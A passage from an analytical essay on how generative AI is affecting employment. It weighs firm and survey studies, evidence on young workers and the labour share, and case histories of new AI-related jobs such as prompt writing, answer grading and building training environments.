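The gain of 10.2 per cent comes from small firms, where it amounts to about three extra people each. The heavy spenders together employed about 44,000 people when they adopted AI, so their gain is about 4,500 jobs. The light spenders employed about 770,000, and their estimated change was −0.6 per cent. Applied to all their staff, the margin of error on that estimate runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. The study is therefore good evidence that small firms which spend heavily on AI grow, but it does not show whether AI adopters as a whole gained or lost jobs.

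It is also unclear how much of the growth AI caused. Heavy spenders were already growing faster than other firms, and in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, their employment differed measurably from the comparison group's. A third of all adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that raises $10 million may hire people and buy AI subscriptions in the same month, and its hiring would count as an effect of AI under this method.

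A growing firm may also take customers from its rivals. If an online travel agency uses AI to win business from a competitor, it might hire two people while the competitor lets two go. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both the gains and the losses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. They found that AI strongly replaces labour in the tasks it can do, but growth at adopting firms makes up for most of the loss, so the overall effect on employment is modest. Workers also did better when AI affected only a few of their tasks, because they could move their effort to the others.

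Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that there is now a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and talk to other doctors.

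Some of the losses may lie outside company payrolls, where the study of headcount would miss them. Ryan Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses Ramp's data on payments to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. After ChatGPT appeared, firms that had relied most on freelancers adopted AI more and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. Either AI did the same work for about a thirtieth of the price, or most of the cut had other causes.

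Surveys of executives point to small effects on jobs so far. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI but reported little effect on employment. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), based mainly on 603 American finance executives, found little sign of job cuts but an expected shift from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones, especially at larger firms.

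### Fear of losing a job

Workers expect much worse. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 per cent. The average was 25 per cent among people who used AI at work, and those who used it for more hours worried more. The most worried were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics, while the least worried were more likely to use it for writing.

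Among people who did not use AI at work, 53 per cent put the chance below 5 per cent, so a minority with much greater fears raises the average.

Hartley and colleagues then compared occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect less. Their estimates suggested slightly fewer job advertisements and slightly more layoffs in the more affected occupations, but the differences were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the fears "are not borne out". That is true of the period it studied, but workers who answered in March 2026 were talking about the time until March 2028. The link between use and worry is relevant to the automation lag, because people who watch AI do their core tasks every day may know something about how soon it could take them over. They may still be poor judges of whether their employer would then need them.

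### Young workers

The most widely cited evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of workers from the payroll company ADP, up to September 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones. If employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 6 per cent over the same period, that relative decline would mean an actual fall of about 11 per cent. In their August 2026 revision, they still argue that some workers could be harmed early because AI is good at codified knowledge work, the kind people can learn from books and manuals.

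Iscenko and Millet (2026) say this result gave academic support to headlines about disappearing entry-level jobs. The main objection to it is timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when interest rates were rising. Software firms that had borrowed cheaply to expand would have cut back on junior staff then whether or not AI existed.

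Other measures conflict. The heavy AI spenders in Kharazian and colleagues' data hired more entry-level staff, and the entry-level share of their workforce rose. Among the light spenders, which are much bigger firms, that share fell by half a percentage point. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and calls their job market the most challenging in years. Yet in September 2026 unemployment among all 20- to 24-year-olds was unusually close to the national rate. Both can be true, since many people in their early twenties have no degree and do work that AI has hardly affected.

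AI has likely reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and interest rates probably explain part of the fall. In accounts cited by SIEPR researchers, human resources executives said firms more often avoid hiring for a role than lay people off. This would hurt new graduates first and would not appear in layoff counts.

### A million jobs gained and 200,000 lost

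In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created around one million jobs in America, while employers had attributed roughly 200,000 layoffs to it since mid-2023. Two of its calculations add up to about one million jobs. Five industries involved in building data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had about 320,000 more workers than wider trends would suggest. Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists was about 730,000 above trend. On these figures, the data-centre boom accounts for about 30 per cent of the gain.

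The proportion was far higher for 2024 alone by another count. *AI's Job Impact* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attributes 119,900 direct jobs that year to AI, more than 110,000 of them in data-centre construction, compared with 12,700 job losses. Most of The Economist's larger total consists of professionals whom ITIF would not count as directly employed by AI.

Data centre construction jobs provide little evidence about new tasks. Each large data centre needs about 1,500 workers on site for up to three years, but most of them do the same work electricians and builders did before. Demand for that work could end when construction does, even if none of it is automated.

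The 730,000 figure is harder to interpret. The Economist compares these occupations with professional employment as a whole and acknowledges that AI did not create all of the jobs. But AI may also have slowed hiring in other professions, which would inflate the estimate. Suppose there are 5 million technical workers, and employment in both technical and other professions would have grown by 10 per cent without AI. If AI creates no technical jobs but cuts growth in the other professions to 2 per cent, technical employment grows by 8 percentage points more than the rest, and the method wrongly counts 400,000 technical jobs as created by AI.

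The 200,000 figure could overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call AI washing. Fortune (2026) reports that employers attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, 4.5 per cent of all the cuts they announced. The economist Till von Wachter, in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026), calls AI's role in layoffs "notoriously hard to pin" down. The count also leaves out people whom firms never hired or did not replace. If an occupation of 2 million people shrinks by 10 per cent through retirement while employment elsewhere grows by 2.5 per cent, it has 250,000 fewer jobs than if it had grown at the same rate, without any layoffs. The United States has lost roughly a tenth of its customer-service jobs since the start of 2023, and about 15 per cent of its jobs for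 secretaries and administrative assistants.

The net gain of 800,000 is based on the more generous measure for gains, employment above trend, but only on announced layoffs for losses. Measuring both the same way would be fairer and would probably give a smaller net figure, though it could still be positive. LinkedIn counted about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025, a figure that does not depend on a trend.

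### High employment and a falling labour share

The US labour market was healthy overall in the autumn of 2026. Employers cut 23,000 jobs in July but added 162,000 in August, and The Economist notes that unemployment, at 4.1 per cent, was lower than in almost 90 per cent of months over the past half-century. But employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

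Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from production in the country. The 49.6 per cent figure excludes self-employed people's earnings, so it is lower than broader estimates of the labour share, such as 60.5 per cent for North America in 2020.

Economists who use task models watch the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, because automation can lower it while employment and wages both rise. For example, an insurance broker with ten employees might earn $1 million a year and pay each of them $60,000, or 60 per cent of its income in total. AI then takes over much of the paperwork, the firm handles more clients, and its income rises to $1.5 million. It keeps all ten people and raises their pay by 25 per cent to $75,000 each, but the labour share falls to 50 per cent because machines now do more of the tasks. If new tasks for people had kept pace, the share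 would have held up, but the unemployment rate would have been the same.

Labor's share of income can also fall without tasks moving to machines. Chip makers and cloud companies pay little of their income in wages, so the national share falls as they grow, even if every firm divides its income as before. AI equipment also wears out quickly, and gross domestic income includes the money firms set aside to replace it. If $500 billion of servers lasts five years and earns enough to cover its replacement, that adds $100 billion a year to the income that does not go to workers. Labor's share would also fall if a few dominant firms raised their prices. A rise in self-employment would lower it too, because the statistics would no longer count those people's earnings as employee pay.

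The labour share had also been falling since the early 2000s, long before chatbots. AI had probably not yet taken over enough tasks from workers to explain much of the latest fall, since only about 2 per cent of businesses in the Census survey said it had done work that an employee used to do, most of them for a small number of tasks. However, large firms use AI more, and they count for more in the national accounts than in that figure. The method that Acemoglu and Restrepo applied to the decades before 2017 could separate the shift towards chip makers and cloud companies from changes within industries, but it needs several years of industry accounts.

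The high employment rate is weak evidence against the automation argument, and the low labour share is only slightly better evidence for it. Both are consistent with either a long or a short lag.

### Counting tasks without following them

None of these studies follows individual tasks, so none measures how long people keep doing a new one. If a survey found in both 2025 and 2026 that 8 per cent of workers had a new task because of AI, the tasks reported in 2026 could be the same as those in 2025, or they could be newer ones that appeared after AI took over the first set within months.

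Brookings points out that research on AI and jobs misses new occupations because it covers only existing ones, which have data. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI use at the level of tasks, but it uses a fixed list of existing tasks, so it would miss new ones.

The Census Bureau could collect better evidence because it surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks for a year. Its AI questions ran for only 12 weeks, so most firms would have answered them once. If it asked each firm to name one new task, then asked in each later survey whether a person or a machine was doing it, a year of answers would show how many of those tasks had been automated.

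## Case histories: jobs that generative AI created

Four kinds of work that grew alongside generative AI are recent and public enough to trace individually: writing prompts, grading AI answers, building training environments and directing coding agents.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether people or machines do the work. Companies once employed many typists. When managers got their own computers, many began typing their own letters, so the job title faded even though people still did the typing. A job can also employ more people after machines take over most of its tasks, if machines cannot do the hardest part and demand for it grows. The automation lag ends only when machines do most of the task itself.

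### Writing prompts

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some companies began hiring prompt engineers to write instructions for AI models. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software, early offers went as high as $375,000 a year and did not require a technical degree. People Matters, a human-resources publication, reports that searches for the role on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30.

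Those figures measure job seekers' interest, and employers may never have wanted many prompt engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, collected LinkedIn job advertisements from 60 countries on 7 April 2025. Of 20,662 advertisements for five kinds of data and AI job, 72 were for prompt engineers and 8,272 for data engineers. Without an earlier count, we cannot tell whether the number of advertisements for prompt engineers had fallen.

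The advertisements do show that the task moved into other jobs. Prompt engineering appears 47 times among the skills in advertisements for prompt engineers, and 285 times in those for the other four jobs. *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025) quotes Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, who calls it a good skill to have but "not an entire title". TechSpot adds that employers usually fold it into jobs such as machine learning engineer. Most of the decline of the title is therefore like the decline of the typist, whose task also moved into other jobs.

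AI did take over parts of the task. Some employers in Vu and Oppenlaender's sample asked for chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to reason step by step before it answers. Researchers described the technique in January 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons this way without being told to. This is one of the few new tasks whose appearance and automation can both be dated, and they were less than three years apart.

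Agents took over more of prompt engineering from late 2025, when Vu and Oppenlaender think they became practical for everyday use. Korinek and Suh divided the work into seven steps. An agent can now draft a prompt, enter it, read and evaluate the result, and decide whether to try again, but a person still has to decide what they want. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years. The specialists' tricks did go out of date quickly, but far more people write prompts now than in 2022.

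### Grading answers

People labelled photographs for machine learning long before 2022. Chatbots added two tasks, writing ideal answers and grading the model's answers. Thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI did both for ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of people whose job is to teach AI to replace them.

By 2025 AI companies worried that models trained on these grades sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to use. They began paying professionals to write detailed checklists of what good work looks like, which an AI grader can apply any number of times. If marking an answer by hand takes five minutes, marking 128 attempts at one task would take a person almost 11 hours. A lawyer who spends four hours writing a checklist doesn't have to mark any of them. About three years after marking became a mass job, AI had taken over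 much of the repetitive work. People kept the harder part, deciding what counts as good, along with some of the marking. One worker in 凤凰网's account graded chatbot conversations by hand.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 generalist "tutors" from its largest team and announced that it would expand its specialist tutors tenfold, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*. By March 2026 it was recruiting traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes. In June it paused hiring of specialists as well (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026)). The specialists' boom at xAI lasted about nine months. That does not mean its chatbot had learned finance,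 because xAI's rivals mostly buy this work from outside contractors and xAI may have decided to do the same.

The pay gap between ordinary labellers and specialists has widened. If AI Productivity, a small news site, is right, Mercor ended a project that employed about 5,000 labellers in late 2025 and cut the hourly rate for such work from $21 to $16, while it paid dermatologists up to $250. The lower rate could reflect a surplus of applicants as easily as competition from AI. Mercor's revenue and hours for early 2026 imply average pay of roughly $80 an hour, if it earned about the same in each quarter. But with some 30,000 people working there each week, each person averages only about six and a half hours.

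The work is also insecure. According to 凤凰网, Katya, a content marketer whose field had lost much of its work to AI, took a job writing questions and ideal answers for Mercor. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. The job ended because the client stopped buying, which can happen long before AI is able to do the work.

Meta moved its own employees into AI training. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, estimated in June 2026 that one in five or six of the company's engineers might be labelling data full time, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. The unit had about 6,500 people, many of whom had to join and called themselves draftees. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admitted mistakes in a memo to staff (Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift*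 (2026)). The number of AI trainers therefore grew partly because Meta ordered its engineers to do the work, and another reorganisation could reverse that growth.

### Building environments

Selling simulated workplaces to AI developers became a sizeable trade only around 2025. Mechanize, one of the best-documented suppliers, started in April of that year. In February 2026 it advertised a job with a base salary of $350,000 and listed its team size as about 20 (Mechanize, 2026). Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reports that by August Mechanize had about 35 people and Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee, to hire some of them and license the technology. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) that Google completed the deal in September.

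In a guide for job applicants, Mechanize says its engineers rarely write code themselves because people are "too slow" at it. They direct coding agents, which build features, write tests and analyse the records of other agents' attempts at a task. AI already does some of the task creation too, and the company expects to hand over more of it.

Writing code is an old task, so automating it within a new job is weak evidence of how long new tasks stay with people. The new task is to design an exercise that current models fail for a good reason. In one bad example from the guide, the instructions told the model to submit its work to the main branch, the official version of a project. The model put it in the main branch of its own copy, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero. An engineer has to notice that the instructions were at fault. A typical task takes a week, most of which is spent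 on checks like this.

This job grew because people still had to do its hardest part. Better models make that part harder, because it takes more ingenuity to devise a task they can't solve. SemiAnalysis reports that Mechanize expects only one good task a week from engineers who earn more than $400,000 a year. The guide tells new engineers to take their first idea and make it ten times harder.

People may not do the checking for long. In another advertisement, Mechanize mentions automating parts of quality control, and Polymath, which also develops environments, has advertised for engineers to design agents that check its data. AI took on part of this new task within about a year and a half of Mechanize's founding, but there is no evidence yet that it does most of the checking.

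### Directing coding agents

Many ordinary software engineers now direct agents too, as environment builders do. On Noahpinion, Smith describes this work as figuring out what code to ask for, making sure the agents write what the engineer wanted, and fitting the result into a product. Few of these engineers have a new job title, so job postings can't be used to count them. Software developers' share of total employment has risen even though they write less code themselves, and Smith has heard of firms that hoped to replace engineers and then had to hire many back. The rising share is consistent with people still doing the hard part of the work, although the boom in building AI also increases demand for developers.

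An internal Meta memo set the goal that agents would do most of the building, testing and shipping of software while engineers monitored them, according to a Reuters report summarised in longform.social's *Meta moves fast toward a world where AI builds the software* (2026). By August Meta had reportedly dropped a related restructuring, which would have eliminated thousands of jobs, because the AI was not good enough (Shanklin, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, 2026), although few companies had more money or motive to make such a plan work.

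Smith expects that people will always have jobs keeping agents on track, because agents that act more freely are less predictable. Even if he is right, the number of jobs depends on how many agents one person can direct. If each engineer goes from directing ten agents to a hundred, employment will fall unless customers want about ten times as much software. At Mechanize, agents already do some of the checking of other agents, less than a year after agents became common.

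### Four years against several decades

| Work | Became common | What AI took over | Time taken | What happened to the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | Late 2022 | Standard techniques, then much of the drafting and revising | 2 to 3 years | Other jobs absorbed the task |
| Grading chatbot answers | 2022 | Much of the marking against a checklist | About 3 years | Some generalists lost work; demand moved to specialists |
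| Building environments | 2025 | Coding and part of task design | Under 2 years | Grew |
| Directing coding agents | Late 2025 | Some checking of other agents | Under 1 year | Became part of software jobs |

Machines took 40 to 60 years to replace most local telephone operators, and jobs related to a new technology have typically peaked after about 35 years. The times in the table are far shorter, but they measure how long AI took to do some of the work, while the operators' figure is for most of it.

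It is fairer to compare the jobs at the same age. In 1882, four years after the first telephone exchange opened, no machine could connect a call, and Strowger's patent came nine years later. The four kinds of AI work are at most about four years old, and AI already does part of each. This difference is the best evidence in these histories that the lag has become shorter for some tasks.

These cases cannot show how much shorter the lag is in general, because for work that began in 2022 we can see only the automation that happened within four years. If machines took over 10 of 100 new tasks after two years and the other 90 after thirty, the ten cases finished by 2026 would suggest a lag of two years, when the true average is about 27.

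All four jobs are also unusually closely tied to AI. The work happens on screens, where it is easy to record, and the employers know the models better than anyone. Much of the work exists to make up for a model's weaknesses, so every better model removes some of it. A new model has no comparable effect on the work of a wind turbine technician. Publicity probably also biases the sample toward short-lived jobs, because a $375,000 job that fades within two years makes a better story than a small office task that stays with people for decades.

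The sample can also understate how quickly AI automates new work. Like the Census index, it misses any task that machines did from the first day. Developers are also spending heavily to get ahead of each other, which can keep trainers and environment builders employed in numbers that might not last if investment fell. A wider sample would probably show longer lags for the tasks that people did. It would probably also include an unknown number of tasks that no person ever did.

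### Is training AI a lasting job?

Foody thinks the largest of these jobs, training AI, has hardly begun. He compares the people who do it with the workers who designed machines and kept them running after the industrial revolution. In an interview quoted by Pathless Path, he predicts that investment bankers will build environments and train agents instead of doing the analysis themselves. They would need no technical knowledge of AI beyond being able to spot the model's mistakes.

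*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives, calls this the one clear example of new work that AI has triggered. Foody told the columnist that Mercor would expand its pool of contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would take the pool from 30,000 people to 3 million, and four would take it to 300 million, nearly twice the number of people with jobs in the United States.

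The journalist Josh Dzieza makes the main objection in a passage that Longreads quotes. He writes that the number of people doing data work may keep rising, but each gig lasts only until machines can copy it. Because expertise takes a person years to build, he argues, people will eventually have no skills left to sell. Foody accepts that trainers are needed only while they can do things AI cannot, so the two disagree mainly about how long that will last.

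A rough calculation supports Dzieza's view. At Mechanize's pace of one task a week, one person would need about 18 years to make the 850 practice tasks in the earlier example of an office environment. A million trainers could therefore make about 56,000 such sets a year. At that rate, they could make one for each of the roughly 35,000 job titles in the Census index in less than eight months. Some jobs would need many sets, and better models would need harder ones, but these needs would have to multiply the work many times over to keep millions of people busy.

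Mercor hopes to teach AI each company's own methods separately. That would multiply the work, but only until models can learn a company's methods as a new employee does, by reading its files and asking questions. People would also have to want the job. The consultant who writes Pathless Path doubts that many would find it satisfying to produce work that only a machine will use, and the experience of Meta's draftees gives his view some support.

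The supply of experts who can train AI may also shrink. An accountant can correct an AI's accounts because she spent years doing accounts. If AI does the accounts from now on, fewer young accountants will learn enough to correct it, and those who do will have less left to teach it. New tasks could keep trainers in work, but only if people learn them before AI does.
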